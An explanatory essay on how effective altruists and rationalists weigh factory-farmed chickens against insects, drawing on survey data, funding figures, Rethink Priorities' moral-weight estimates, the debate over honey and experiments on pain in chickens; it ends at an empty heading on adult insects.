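# Factory farming, insect suffering and whether the rationalist community's priorities are sound

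## What rationalists and effective altruists say they prioritise, and what they fund

Factory farming is the raising of animals indoors, in large numbers and at low cost, for meat, eggs and milk. Chickens outnumber all the other birds and mammals in the system, but producers now kill more fish, shrimp and insects each year than chickens. For about fifteen years, rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities, have tried to work out how bad factory farming is compared with malaria, pandemics and other problems donors could fund. Many of them put the suffering of farmed chickens near the top of the list. A smaller number rank insects above chickens, because insects are so numerous and nobody can be sure that they feel nothing.

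The rationalist community gathers around the forum LessWrong and blogs such as Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten. Its members try to reason explicitly about what to believe and do, usually using probabilities. Effective altruism is a movement of people who look for the ways of helping others that do the most good, then fund them or work on them. Outsiders tend to treat the two as one group, as does anyone who argues from what "the community" thinks.

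Rationalists and effective altruists overlap only partly. In the 2023 LessWrong census, a volunteer survey of the forum's users, 28% of respondents considered themselves members of effective altruism, 35% answered "sorta" and 37% said no. A year later, 26% said yes and 43% said no. In Alexander's 2025 reader survey, only 12% identified outright as effective altruists and 13% as rationalists. Nearly all the good survey data on animals come from effective altruists, so those findings apply to roughly a quarter to three fifths of LessWrong's census respondents, depending on whether "sorta" counts as membership.

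### The terms of the argument

Cause prioritisation means ranking problems by how much good extra money or work on each would do. The usual method looks at three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem, tractability is how readily the problem gives way to extra effort, and neglectedness is how little money and work it already receives. Written as a product, the three give the quantity a donor cares about:

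good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

Neglectedness explains why effective altruists so often favour obscure causes. An extra million dollars doubles the funding of a field that has one million but adds only 0.1% to that of a field that has a billion.

Comparisons between humans and animals rely on three concepts. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. Moral weight is how much an animal's welfare counts relative to a human's in a decision, so a hen with a moral weight of 0.1 counts for a tenth of a person in a comparable state. A disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, is one year of healthy human life lost to illness or early death. Health economists use DALYs to compare treatments for different diseases, and people who rank causes convert other benefits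 into DALYs too, including benefits to hens.

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If someone who reasons this way thinks there is a 10% chance that ants feel pain, they count harm to ants at a tenth of what it would be if ants certainly felt pain, rather than rounding it down to zero. The argument for insects depends on not rounding down, because a small probability multiplied by a very large number of insects can still give a large total.

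### What effective altruists say

The best evidence on effective altruists' priorities is the 2024 EA Survey, in which about 1,850 people rated causes on a five-step scale from no resources to top priority. Rethink Priorities, the research group that ran the survey, also produced the most commonly used estimates in this debate of how intensely animals can feel.

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
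|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

More respondents chose animal welfare than biosecurity as their top priority, but animal welfare's average rating was lower because around 45% thought it should get no more than significant resources. A large group was sympathetic to animal welfare but would put other causes first.

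When the survey began in 2015, global health led easily. Support for animal welfare has risen steadily since the survey first listed it, and between 2022 and 2024 only animal welfare and AI risks gained support. Some of the rise for animal welfare may come from a change in who answers. By one reader's count, about 40% fewer people took part in 2024 than in 2022. Respondents who call themselves highly engaged rate animal welfare higher than casual ones do, so if the casual respondents stopped answering, the average would rise without anybody changing their mind.

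Rethink Priorities also asked respondents to divide the movement's resources by percentage. On average, they allocated about 37% to near-term causes that help humans, 35% to longtermist causes (those aimed at the far future, including the prevention of global catastrophes), 24% to near-term causes that help animals, and around 10% to everything else. The figures add up to more than 100 because the analysts averaged each category separately. In every category, a few people allocated everything and others nothing. Engagement was the only trait with a clear effect in all categories. Highly engaged respondents allocated more to longtermist causes than the less engaged did (39% versus 30%), slightly more to animals, and less to near-term human causes (30% versus 46%).

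Respondents' diets fit with this. About a quarter (25.5%) were vegan, 20.3% were vegetarian, and 25.4% were ordinary omnivores.

Respondents also rated, on a five-point scale, their agreement that ants are more than 10% likely to have valenced experience, meaning experience that feels good or bad. They then rated the same statement with the threshold at 50%. On average they somewhat agreed with the 10% version and were neutral on the 50% version. Agreement had risen by about a tenth of a point since 2022. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* describes beliefs about insect sentience as strongly associated with prioritising animal welfare.

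That association could be causal in either direction. Taking ants seriously might lead a person to rank animals higher, or years of caring about hens might make it easier to believe that ants have inner lives. A survey taken at a single time can't distinguish between the two.

The survey also can't settle whether effective altruists rank factory farming above insects, because it listed "animal welfare" as a single item. A respondent who called it a top priority may have been thinking of caged hens, wild ants, or both. The survey does show that the typical respondent already accepts the premise needed for the case for insects, that the probability of insect sentience is too large to ignore.

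It is less clear whether they would follow that premise to its conclusion. Getting from a 10% chance to a large expected harm requires being roughly risk-neutral, which means treating a one-in-ten chance of a huge benefit as equal to a certain benefit a tenth the size. Respondents somewhat agreed that they were comfortable backing interventions with a low probability of success and a high impact. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that they endorse being roughly risk-neutral even if that raises the odds of having no impact at all.

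### What rationalists say

Much less is known about rationalists. In 2023, 558 people took the LessWrong census, which had well over a hundred questions. They gave their probabilities that aliens exist and that God exists, but they were not asked to rate causes against each other or say whether insects can suffer. The only question close to the subject was about diet.

| | 2024 EA Survey | 2023 LessWrong census |
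|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 25.5% | 7.2% |
| Vegetarian | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| Cut down or restrict meat in some other way | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| No restriction on animal products | 25.4% | 50.8% |

Vegans are more than three times as common among the effective altruists. Diet is a crude measure of moral priorities, since some people give up meat for their health or the climate, and many who worry about hens still eat eggs. Even so, the difference is so large that the EA Survey's figures for animals can't safely be applied to LessWrong. If anything, they probably overstate how much the average LessWrong reader cares about farmed animals.

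The census is more informative about respondents' underlying ethics. In 2023, 64% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. This is the moral view that most naturally supports ranking causes by expected value. But when respondents rated how far they identified with various labels on a scale from 1 to 7, "risk-neutral" averaged 3.1, well below "rationalist" at 5.4. They tend to judge acts by their consequences but are wary of long shots, and a person with both attitudes could accept every number in the argument for insects and still decline to fund work on insect suffering.

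Census respondents also reported how much they gave to charity in the past year. The median was $100 in 2023 and $300 in 2024, while a few large donors raised the means to thousands of dollars. The published results do not break down giving by cause.

Later rounds of the census add little. The 2024 census drew 279 people, half as many as the year before, and its published results include no question on diet. Screwtape opened another round, the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), in December 2025 and planned to publish an analysis in late January 2026. As of mid-2026, LessWrong's index of survey posts, *Surveys*, listed the announcement but no results.

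Alexander's surveys are about ten times larger, but his posts on the results report no findings on animals. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024) covers 5,981 responses, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) covers 5,975. In the 2025 post he picked out the answers that interested him most, including readers' views on Donald Trump, long COVID and the right sentence for shoplifters. He has posted the individual answers of the roughly 5,500 people who agreed to share them, so readers could look further.

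An older and much smaller poll addresses the question more directly. In 2019 Alexander asked his Tumblr readers how many of each kind of animal would be morally equal to one human. The median answer among the fifty who replied was 500 chickens or 4,000 lobsters, which makes one chicken worth eight lobsters. According to *Perceived Moral Value of Animals and Cortical Neuron Count*, a commenter called Tibbar then repeated the exercise with 263 paid online workers, whose medians were 25 chickens and 60 lobsters, making one chicken worth 2.4 lobsters.

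The poll compared chickens with lobsters rather than insects, and fifty Tumblr followers cannot represent a whole community. Both groups valued one chicken above one lobster, but on their valuations enough lobsters could outweigh a chicken. By the Tumblr followers' figures, nine lobsters in pain are worse than one chicken in the same pain. Someone can therefore value one chicken above one insect and still be committed to prioritising insects as a cause if enough of them are suffering.

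### Where the money goes

In January 2026, a fundraiser at Senterra Funders, which encourages donors to support farmed-animal charities, compared effective altruists' stated priorities with their spending in *EA is underfunding animal advocacy*. The stated priorities came from the EA Survey and a 2024 poll connected with the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who lead effective altruist organisations. Members and leaders wanted between 18% and 24% of resources to go to animals, but the actual share of the money was about 7%.

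Jobs are also unevenly distributed. Among EA Survey respondents who worked in effective altruism in 2024, 42% worked on AI risks, 19% on global health and 18% on animal welfare, though they could pick more than one area. When other catastrophic risks are counted with AI, nearly four respondents worked on such risks for every one who worked on animal welfare.

The fundraiser who made the comparison acknowledged that it was rough and hurried, and that their job is to raise money for animal advocacy. The sources categorise causes differently, and nobody agrees on which money counts as effective altruist money.

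The spending figures come mostly from *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), a spreadsheet built from the large funders' public grant databases. Its compiler estimated the 2025 totals from part of a year. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, had published what looked like a complete list only up to the end of June, so the compiler doubled its total for the first half. Readers soon noticed that the database of the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. The compiler then revised the figures, and the January comparison used the revised ones. The comparison left out Founders Pledge, a sizeable source of donations, because it was unclear how that money was split between causes.

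A commenter raised a more basic objection, that being an effective altruist funder is a matter of degree. Many foundations support the same charities without using the label, and they may well provide most of the money those charities receive. If so, the 7% describes only a handful of institutions and is a poor guide to the total sum that reaches animals. The trend also depends on which funders are counted. On the spreadsheet's original figures, grants for animal welfare fell by 23% between 2022 and 2024, while survey support for animals was rising. But the original list omitted funders that others have since counted, and their totals show effective altruist funding as a whole rising over part of that period. The 23% figure is therefore too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

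A second estimate is similar. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026), which covers organisations that raise and direct donations to charities they judge effective, puts animal welfare's share at about 10%. This figure is also rough, and was put together with help from the AI model Claude.

| | Average wish in the 2024 EA Survey | Share in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* |
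|---|---|---|
| Near-term human causes | 37% | about 50% (global health) |
| Long-term causes and catastrophic risks | 35% | about 30% |
| Animals | 24% | about 10% |
| Other | about 10% | about 10% (half of it climate) |

The categories don't match exactly, but relabelling can't plausibly explain the gap between 10% and 24%. *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) introduced a website that collects the main funders' published grants and updates them with a script, which should let readers check the shares without the half-year guesswork.

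The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), gives farmed animals a much smaller share of its money than members want, but a larger share than other funders do. It provides about two thirds of the grant dollars in the January data, and in 2025 it gave 9% of its money to farmed animals. The overall figure was 7%, which implies that the remaining funders gave only about 3%.

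Much of that remaining third comes from people who donate through GiveWell. One person who replied to the fundraiser estimated that GiveWell receives three to four times the entire animal advocacy budget from donors other than Coefficient Giving, and guessed that very little of this money comes from people who answer EA surveys. That seems right, because GiveWell's charities are the only ones in the movement with wide mainstream appeal, and someone can buy malaria nets on its recommendation without having heard of cause prioritisation. Excluding those donors raises the animal share from 7% to 9% or 10%, which is still only about half of the lowest figure that members or leaders asked for.

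The fundraiser also wondered whether the message from the movement's leaders had been simplified as it spread. On this theory, the leaders meant that AI safety looked more pressing at the margin, though with wide uncertainty, and that factory farming also seemed really important, but the message became "AI safety is the most pressing problem". This explains funding poorly because, as another reply noted, AI risk also receives less than survey respondents say it should, and only global health receives more. It explains career choices better, given how many people work on AI. Funding and careers can follow different priorities because the donors who give to GiveWell are usually not the graduates choosing between AI safety and animal advocacy.

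Two other commenters gave reasons specific to animals. One argued that most people eat the products of factory farms, whereas most take no part in spreading malaria, so supporting animal advocacy can mean admitting that their own behaviour is inconsistent. The other said that animal advocacy has fewer senior posts and that people tend to leave it for better-funded fields. Neither had data. The first explanation should apply less to effective altruists than to almost anyone else, because so many are vegetarian or vegan, but it could still explain why outside donors hold back.

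Nor is the gap necessarily a failure. Survey averages count every respondent equally, whereas grants reflect the judgement of the few people who control the money, so there was never much reason to expect the two to match. But the budget can't be used as evidence of what members believe, because funders give animals a much lower priority than members do.

### How little goes to insects

Contrasting factory farming with insects is awkward because insects are farmed too. Companies raise black soldier fly larvae and mealworms by the billion, mostly for animal feed. Other insects die when farmers spray their crops, and far more live and die in the wild with no human involvement. These groups raise different practical questions but are easy to confuse. One commenter on the January comparison claimed that about 99% of the animals humans kill come from factory farms, and a dozen readers, presumably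 not thinking of insects, marked their agreement. Another commenter replied that the share might be below half if sea fishing and perhaps the insects killed by spraying were counted.

Their funding seems to show a similar blind spot. The Arthropoda Foundation, which pays scientists to study the welfare of insects and their relatives, granted about $160,000 to seven studies over one year. It estimates that those studies concern at least a trillion farmed animals, so the grants come to well under a thousandth of a cent per animal. The effective altruists' Animal Welfare Fund, which supports work on all kinds of animals, approved $2.48 million across 21 grants in the second half of 2025. GiveWell expected to grant about $350 million in 2025, more than two thousand times the Arthropoda Foundation's $160,000.

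Other groups besides the Arthropoda Foundation work on insects, and there is no reliable total for the field's funding. Figures for "invertebrates" can overstate it because they include shrimp. When Eevee (2024) asked other effective altruists *How much funding do invertebrate welfare organizations get?*, the grants listed in reply included $2 million from Open Philanthropy to a single shrimp charity.

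Effective altruists rank causes by multiplying scale, neglectedness and tractability, so such small sums count in favour of insects. Another $160,000 would double the Arthropoda Foundation's grants and barely change total spending on global health. But neglectedness can't make insects a priority if they feel nothing or if nobody knows how to help them. The foundation exists because so much of that is unknown. Its launch appeal, *Help Fund Insect Welfare Science*, said that traditional science funders would not pay for such research and that effective altruists' money for insects went to advocacy instead. The largest funder in the movement has since withdrawn from work on invertebrates.

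## The calculation that compares harm to chickens with harm to insects

Effective altruists who want to know whether farmed insects matter more than caged hens usually reach for one multiplication:

harm = number of animals × probability of sentience × welfare range × share of that range lost × time

The probability of sentience is the credence, from 0 to 1, that this kind of animal is sentient. The welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states an animal can be in at a given moment, as a fraction of the same distance in humans. If hens have a welfare range of 0.1, the distance between a hen's best and worst possible states is a tenth of a person's. The share lost is the fraction of its welfare range that an animal loses to the harm. If hens have a larger welfare range than bees, a hen that loses a quarter of its range loses more welfare than a bee that loses a quarter of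 its own.

A welfare range describes how strongly an animal can feel, but does not by itself determine the animal's moral weight. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* makes four assumptions to derive moral weights from welfare ranges.

Utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much total welfare as they can, justifies multiplying by the number of animals. The total is irrelevant to anyone who rejects adding up suffering across individuals.

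Hedonism is the view that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences. If friendship or achievement also makes a life go well, people can gain and lose welfare in ways a hen can't, so the hen's welfare range is smaller relative to a person's. Rethink Priorities argues that dropping hedonism might cut the animal figures by about two thirds but not by much more, because pleasure and pain matter a great deal on most rival theories too. A cut of that size matters much more for comparing hens with people than for comparing hens with bees, since presumably neither hens nor bees have much of these other goods.

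Unitarianism is the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whatever the species. Anyone who rejects it can keep the formula and add a factor that discounts animals for not being human. A flat discount on all animals lowers the figures for hens and bees by the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same.

The last assumption is symmetry, meaning that a pleasure and a pain of equal intensity cancel out and that the neutral point, where life is neither good nor bad, is halfway along the range. The position of the neutral point affects the numbers more than one might expect.

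### Moving hens out of cages

Rethink Priorities illustrates the method with invented figures. Suppose chickens have a welfare range of 10%. Over a year in a conventional cage, the average hen is halfway from neutral to the worst state a hen can be in. In a cage-free barn she is a quarter of the way there. Put the human scale at −50 to 50, and the rest follows:

1. The hen's scale is a tenth as long, so it runs from −5 to 5.
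2. She sits at −2.5 in the cage and −1.25 in the barn, a gain of 1.25.
3. One DALY is worth the distance from neutral to full health on the human scale, or 50.
4. The gain is 1.25 ÷ 50, or 0.025 DALYs per hen per year. Moving forty hens for a year does as much good as giving one person a year of healthy life.

The top of the human scale here is the average welfare of an average person in full health, not the greatest bliss a person could feel. Rethink Priorities chose this maximum so that the scale would line up with the DALY. The page that sets out this example gives 10% × 25% as 2.25% in an intermediate step. It should be 2.5%, but the final answer of 0.025 is correct.

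The same page then gives an example in which human welfare runs from 0 to 100 and a hen's from −9 to 1. Her range is still 10% of the human one, but nearly all of it is suffering. The page gives the gain as 0.225 DALYs, but it should be 0.0225, because a quarter of 9 is 2.25 and a DALY now equals 100 units of welfare. The earlier introduction to the project gives 0.0125 for the same hen, because it follows the DALY convention that no human state is worse than death and so puts the whole human scale above zero.

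| Human scale | Hen's scale | Hen's gain | One DALY | DALYs per hen per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | −5 to 5 | 1.25 | 50 | 0.025 |
| 0 to 100 | −5 to 5 | 1.25 | 100 | 0.0125 |
| 0 to 100 | −9 to 1 | 2.25 | 100 | 0.0225 |
| −50 to 50 | −9 to 1 | 2.25 | 50 | 0.045 |

In every row, the hen's welfare range is 10% and her conditions improve by the same amount. The answer still varies almost fourfold depending on where the neutral points are, which nobody knows.

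With Rethink Priorities' median for chickens, 0.332, the symmetrical case gives 0.083 DALYs per hen per year, or one DALY a year for about every twelve hens. The estimate's 5th and 95th percentiles, 0.002 and 0.869, give 0.0005 and 0.22. The median compares how intensely a chicken and a person can feel at a given moment. Because people live far longer, it doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person.

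### Counting sentience only once

The formula has separate terms for probability of sentience and welfare range, but the estimates Rethink Priorities publishes, including 0.332, already combine them. Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* describes a simulation that draws 10,000 values for each animal's welfare range, assuming the animal is sentient, and multiplies each by a drawn probability that it is. Anyone who puts the published figure into the formula should therefore set the probability of sentience to 1.

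The published figures already include the probability of sentience, so multiplying by it again wrongly lowers them, and lowers them most for the animals with the lowest probability. The figure for chickens, whose average probability of sentience in Duffy's model is 0.876, drops by 12%, while the figure for bees drops by 53%, black soldier flies by 71% and silkworms by 92%. A reader who thinks bees are only 10% likely to be sentient can multiply the published figure by roughly 0.1 ÷ 0.466, rather than by 0.1, because it already includes a probability of 0.466.

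The choice between median and mean also matters for small animals. Most of their estimates lie close to zero and a few are very high, which pulls the mean well above the median. For chickens the two are nearly identical (0.332 and 0.326). Anyone reasoning by expected value should use the mean. The table shows how many animals of each kind would match one chicken if every animal, including the chicken, lost the same share of its own range for the same time.

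| | By medians | By means |
|---|---|---|
| Bees | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Shrimp | 11 | 1.7 |
| Black soldier flies | 26 | 7.4 |
| Silkworms | about 170 | 18 |

These numbers are uncertain. Rethink Priorities built them by tallying traits such as learning ability and anxiety-like behaviour, and calls them placeholders. In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) argues that many effective altruists trust the numbers too much.

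### The argument about honey

In mid-2025 Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, applied the calculation to honey. His post *Don't Eat Honey* argues that honey is by far the worst of the commonly eaten animal products. Producing a kilogram of beef takes about 2 days of farmed animal life, a kilogram of chicken 23 and a kilogram of eggs 31, while a kilogram of honey takes more than 200,000 days of bee life.

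Adelstein's honey figure looks odd, but it is well within the range given by two rough calculations. By a common estimate, a worker bee makes a twelfth of a teaspoon of honey in her life, about 0.57 grams, so a kilogram takes about 1,765 bees. That is about 215,000 bee-days if they live four months on average, or 74,000 if they live six weeks, as summer workers do. The second calculation uses a 2019 Rethink Priorities report, which estimated that beekeepers were managing between 1.4 and 4.8 trillion adult bees at any time in 2017. Dividing a year of those bees' lives by world honey output of roughly 1.5 million tonnes gives between 340,000 and 1.2 million bee-days per kilogram. A beekeeper on LessWrong objected that his hives had made 30 pounds in a single week, but a good week in the nectar season doesn't count the bees that keep the hive going for the rest of the year.

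Dividing 23 by 200,000 gives the break-even point. A kilogram of honey does as much harm as a kilogram of chicken if a day of a bee's life is just 0.0115% as bad as a day of a chicken's, or about one part in 8,700. The argument is hard to dismiss because someone can think bees matter a thousand times less than chickens and still find that honey is worse.

Adelstein then assumes that a bee's life is 10% as unpleasant as a chicken's, adjusts for how intensely each can feel, and concludes that honey is over 500 times worse than chicken per kilogram. Under the same assumption, the figure is about 395 times using Rethink Priorities' mean estimates of that intensity and about 186 times using its medians. He therefore overstated the result, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

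Several readers pointed out that nobody eats honey by the kilogram. One put a typical serving at 10 to 30 grams, and another noted that no one swaps a 200-gram steak for 200 grams of honey. A 20-gram serving of honey takes 4,000 bee-days, and a 150-gram serving of chicken takes 3.45 chicken-days. Comparing these servings raises the break-even point to about 0.086%, 7.5 times the figure for equal weights, which weakens the argument but does not defeat it.

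These break-even points combine everything about the bee, from whether it feels to how bad its day is. Rethink Priorities' median estimates put a bee's welfare range at about 21% of a chicken's, which leaves conditions in the hive as the only unknown. A serving of honey then does as much harm as a serving of chicken if a day in the hive is about 0.4% as bad for a bee as a day in the shed is for a chicken, with each measured as a share of the animal's own welfare range.

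| Share of range a bee-day costs, relative to a chicken-day | Honey's harm ÷ chicken's, per kilogram | Per serving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 186 | 25 |
| 1% | 19 | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 1.9 | 0.25 |

Adelstein called 10% conservative, and a LessWrong commenter who knew something about how broiler chickens live thought 0.1% more reasonable, but neither had measured anything. At 0.1%, a serving of chicken is four times worse than a serving of honey.

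The chicken figure can change too. *Animal Product Impact Scales 2026* (Bryant, 2026) updated the per-serving estimates that Faunalytics, a research group for animal advocates, publishes for American and British food. Chicken luncheon meat ranked highest of 97 products, at more than 9 days of suffering per serving. Compared with that figure, the break-even point for a 20-gram serving of honey is about 0.23%.

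Adelstein also wrote that honey production accounts for 97% of all the time animals spend on farms. A commenter found that the linked source left out shrimp and other marine animals, and the post now limits the claim to honey, poultry and the common livestock mammals. The error is awkward in an argument about numerous small animals, but it doesn't affect whether honey is worse than chicken.

The most heated commenters on LessWrong rejected the idea that a bee's suffering could matter 15% as much as a person's, and some preferred to weigh suffering by neuron count.

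Linch, who used to work at Rethink Priorities, argues in *Eating Honey is (Probably) Fine, Actually* that farmed bees probably have lives worth living. If so, the share of range lost is negative, and the 200,000 bee-days per kilogram count in honey's favour.

Linch's main reason is evolutionary. Worker bees are sterile and pass on their genes through the queen, so natural selection should have made them dread, above all, the collapse of the colony, which most workers never live to see. Foraging and nursing larvae should feel rewarding, because workers who enjoyed these tasks would do them better. Linch adds that beekeepers need active, healthy bees, while chicken farmers don't need active chickens, and that a colony that hates its hive can leave.

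A commenter under Linch's post responded to most of these arguments. Beekeepers sometimes clip the queen's wings to stop the colony leaving, and have bred bees to be docile. Most of a bee's suffering may come just before death, and workers have short lives. Solitary insects should also find gathering food rewarding, so it is unclear why living in a colony makes life better. The commenter estimated about a two-thirds chance that farmed bees have bad lives overall.

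The empirical evidence doesn't settle whether bees in commercial hives have good or bad lives. Rethink Priorities' 2019 report, from which Adelstein drew most of his case, found many problems with commercial beekeeping, including parasites, pesticides, long truck journeys, and winter losses averaging 28.8% of American colonies over thirteen years. But the beekeeper on LessWrong put losses among wild colonies at 25% to 50%, and at nearly 75% in a new colony's first winter. That suggests hives are no worse for bees than tree hollows, but it doesn't show that bees live well in either.

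Even the rebuttal's two-thirds probability that the lives are bad considerably weakens the argument. If good lives would be as good as bad ones are bad, a two-thirds chance of harm and a one-third chance of benefit make the expected harm a third of what it would be if the lives were certainly bad.

Linch also doubts that eating less honey would mean many fewer bees. Beekeepers sell pollination as well as honey, and American beekeepers now earn more from pollination. Bryant faces a similar problem with dairy and assigns 88% of a dairy cow's life to milk and 12% to beef. Splitting an American hive by revenue in the same way would attribute less than half of its bee-days to honey. If there were fewer managed bees, wild pollinators might take their place, and Linch suspects that many of those have worse lives.

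### Which terms decide the answer

In a comparison between two animals, the human scale and the DALY cancel out. Changing a hen's welfare range from a third of a person's to a thirtieth doesn't affect the comparison between honey and chicken, provided the bee's range shrinks in proportion. Four quantities remain, and the dispute gives a rough idea of how much each can change the result.

| Term | Values in play | Effect on honey against chicken |
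|---|---|---|
| Bee-days per kilogram | 74,000 to 1.2 million | 16-fold |
| Amount eaten | equal weights, or 20 g against 150 g | 7.5-fold |
| Bee's weight relative to a chicken's | 0.21 (medians) to 0.45 (means) | 2-fold |
| How bad a bee-day is, relative to a chicken-day | 0.1% to 10% | 100-fold, and it may change sign |

The twofold effect in the third row is misleadingly small because it reflects only the choice between two averages of the same estimate. Rethink Priorities' 90% interval for bees runs from 0 to 0.461. Someone who thinks the true figure is near 0 can dismiss concerns about honey regardless of how bees are kept.

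The numbers of animals make the case for insects striking, and they are among the better-known quantities in the calculation. They determine how low the other terms must be for the harm to chickens to be greater. Whether those terms are that low depends mostly on how intensely a bee can feel and what its days are like. Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project addressed only the intensity. It assumed that someone could work out where in its range of intensity an animal's daily experience falls, and left the details for later.

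## The evidence that chickens and insects can suffer

In Duffy's model, the average probability of sentience is 88% for chickens, 47% for bees and 29% for black soldier flies. These estimates depend on experiments with hot probes, sugar water and painkillers. All of this evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe another animal's feelings.

### Reflexes and felt pain

Nociception is the detection of damage, or of something about to cause it, by nerve cells called nociceptors. Pain is the unpleasant experience that usually accompanies it in people. Nociception can occur without pain. In Asterisk's *The case for insect consciousness*, Bob Fischer, a philosopher who works for Rethink Priorities, gives the example of someone who touches a hot stove. They pull their hand back before it hurts because one signal goes only as far as the spinal cord, which triggers the movement, while a slower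 signal travels on to the brain.

An animal that felt no pain would still jerk away from a flame if it had the reflex, so jerking away is very weak evidence of pain. Unlike people, hens and bees can't say that it hurts, so researchers predict how pain would change an animal's behaviour beyond the reflex and test the prediction. According to *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (2025), a review of research on crustaceans, this can build agreement about how likely a group of animals is to feel pain, but absolute certainty is impossible. Any behaviour that pain would explain might also come from an animal that feels nothing.

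### Eight criteria for pain

The checklist that dominates the debate about invertebrates comes from a 2021 report by the philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues at the London School of Economics. The UK government relied on it when it recognised octopuses, crabs and their relatives in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, set out its eight criteria:

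1. Nociceptors: the animal has nerve cells that respond specifically to harmful stimuli.
2. Integrative brain regions: parts of its brain combine information from several senses.
3. Integrated nociception: nerve pathways link the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Analgesia: the animal's own chemistry, or a drug such as a painkiller, changes how it responds to harm.
5. Motivational trade-offs: it weighs harm against reward.
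6. Flexible self-protection: it tends, guards or grooms the injured spot.
7. Associative learning: it learns which cues predict harm and finds new ways to avoid it.
8. Analgesia preference: when injured, it seeks out painkillers.

An animal group that meets five of the eight criteria with high or very high confidence counts as showing "strong evidence" of sentience, enough for the law to treat it as sentient. But Fischer and colleagues stress that nobody who uses the checklist claims that meeting five criteria makes the probability of sentience higher than any particular value, even 50%.

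They have good reason for caution. Unconscious people meet the first four criteria, since they have nociceptors, integrative brain regions and the pathways between them, and they respond to painkillers. Rats still protect an injured spot after surgeons have disconnected the upper brain, and cats in the same condition can learn simple associations. Of the criteria on Fischer and colleagues' list, only trade-offs and seeking out painkillers have no known counterexample.

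The unconscious people are a weaker objection than they seem, because a person under anaesthetic still has the nervous system needed for pain, which is what the first four criteria test for. The rats and cats are a stronger objection, because they lack the parts of the brain that most people associate with feeling.

### Painkillers and lame chickens

Most experiments on pain in chickens use painkillers. Broilers, the chickens raised for meat, often walk badly. In a survey of conventional Danish flocks, 77% of the birds had at least a slight gait defect. If lame birds are in pain, a painkiller should improve their walking, and a bird that can learn which feed contains the drug should eat more of it.

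In *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, Danbury and colleagues (2000) let lame and sound broilers from commercial flocks choose between two feeds, one of which contained carprofen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than sound birds did, and the lamer the bird, the larger the share of drugged feed in its diet. The lame birds' walking improved as the dose rose.

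Chickens in an earlier experiment seemed to be treating their own pain, but later tests have not supported that result. *Effects of carprofen, meloxicam and butorphanol on broiler chickens' performance* (Hothersall, Caplen and colleagues, 2016) reports that Siegel and colleagues failed to replicate it in 2011. In *Self-administration of an Analgesic Does Not Alleviate Pain in Beak Trimmed Chickens*, Freire, Glatz and Hinch (2008) offered feed containing the painkiller carprofen to 80 young hens, some with intact beaks and some with trimmed ones. Hens trimmed a week earlier pecked at a sensor with half the force of intact hens, which suggests their beaks were sore. Yet trimmed hens ate no more of the carprofen feed than intact ones. Carprofen may not relieve pain from severed nerves, in which case the hens had no reason to choose it.

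Tests of walking and standing give more support, though the results conflict. McGeown and colleagues reported in *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens* (1999) that sound birds crossed an obstacle course in about 11 seconds and lame birds in about 34. Lame birds on carprofen took 18. Hothersall and colleagues put a barrier between the feeder and the drinker and counted crossings over five hours. Lame birds crossed about 3 times and sound birds about 14, and neither carprofen nor a similar drug, meloxicam, made a significant difference. They also stood each bird in shallow water, which chickens dislike sitting in, and timed how long it stayed on its feet. Both drugs helped the lame birds stand longer.

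Anti-inflammatory drugs reduce swelling as well as pain, and a less swollen joint may work better whether or not it hurt. To separate the two effects, Hothersall and colleagues gave some birds butorphanol, an opioid that does not reduce inflammation. It did not help lame birds stand for longer, and it seemed to make birds drowsy in the obstacle test, so it remained unclear whether the anti-inflammatory drugs worked by relieving pain or by reducing swelling.

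Other groups found even less. Knowledge Scotland's *Evidence of pain in broiler chickens* reports that meloxicam changed neither the gait nor the behaviour of moderately lame broilers, although the researchers had first checked that the drug helped birds with known leg discomfort. In *Are changes in behavior of fast-growing broilers with slight gait impairment*, Riber, Herskin and colleagues (2020) gave 192 broilers carprofen on one day and saline on another. Carprofen changed some behaviours even in birds that walked normally. Pain may be more widespread than lameness, or the drug may affect behaviour in some other way.

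Better evidence comes from laying hens, many of which break the keel, or breastbone. Nasr, Browne and colleagues (2013), in *Positive affective state induced by opioid analgesia in laying hens*, trained 35 hens with broken keels and 12 without to associate one place with an injection of butorphanol, an opioid, and another with saline. They concluded that the opioid put the injured hens into a positive state. A preference for a remembered place is hard to explain by a reflex or a looser joint. Armstrong, Rufener and colleagues (2020), in *Keel bone fractures induce a depressive-like state in laying hens*, used slower growth of new cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, as a marker of how the hens were faring, because chronic stress slows this growth.

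The negative results are weak evidence against sentience in chickens. They concern which injuries hurt and which drugs relieve the pain, so they mainly affect the estimate of how much of its welfare range a bird loses to a given harm, which is a separate term in the calculation.

### Adult insects

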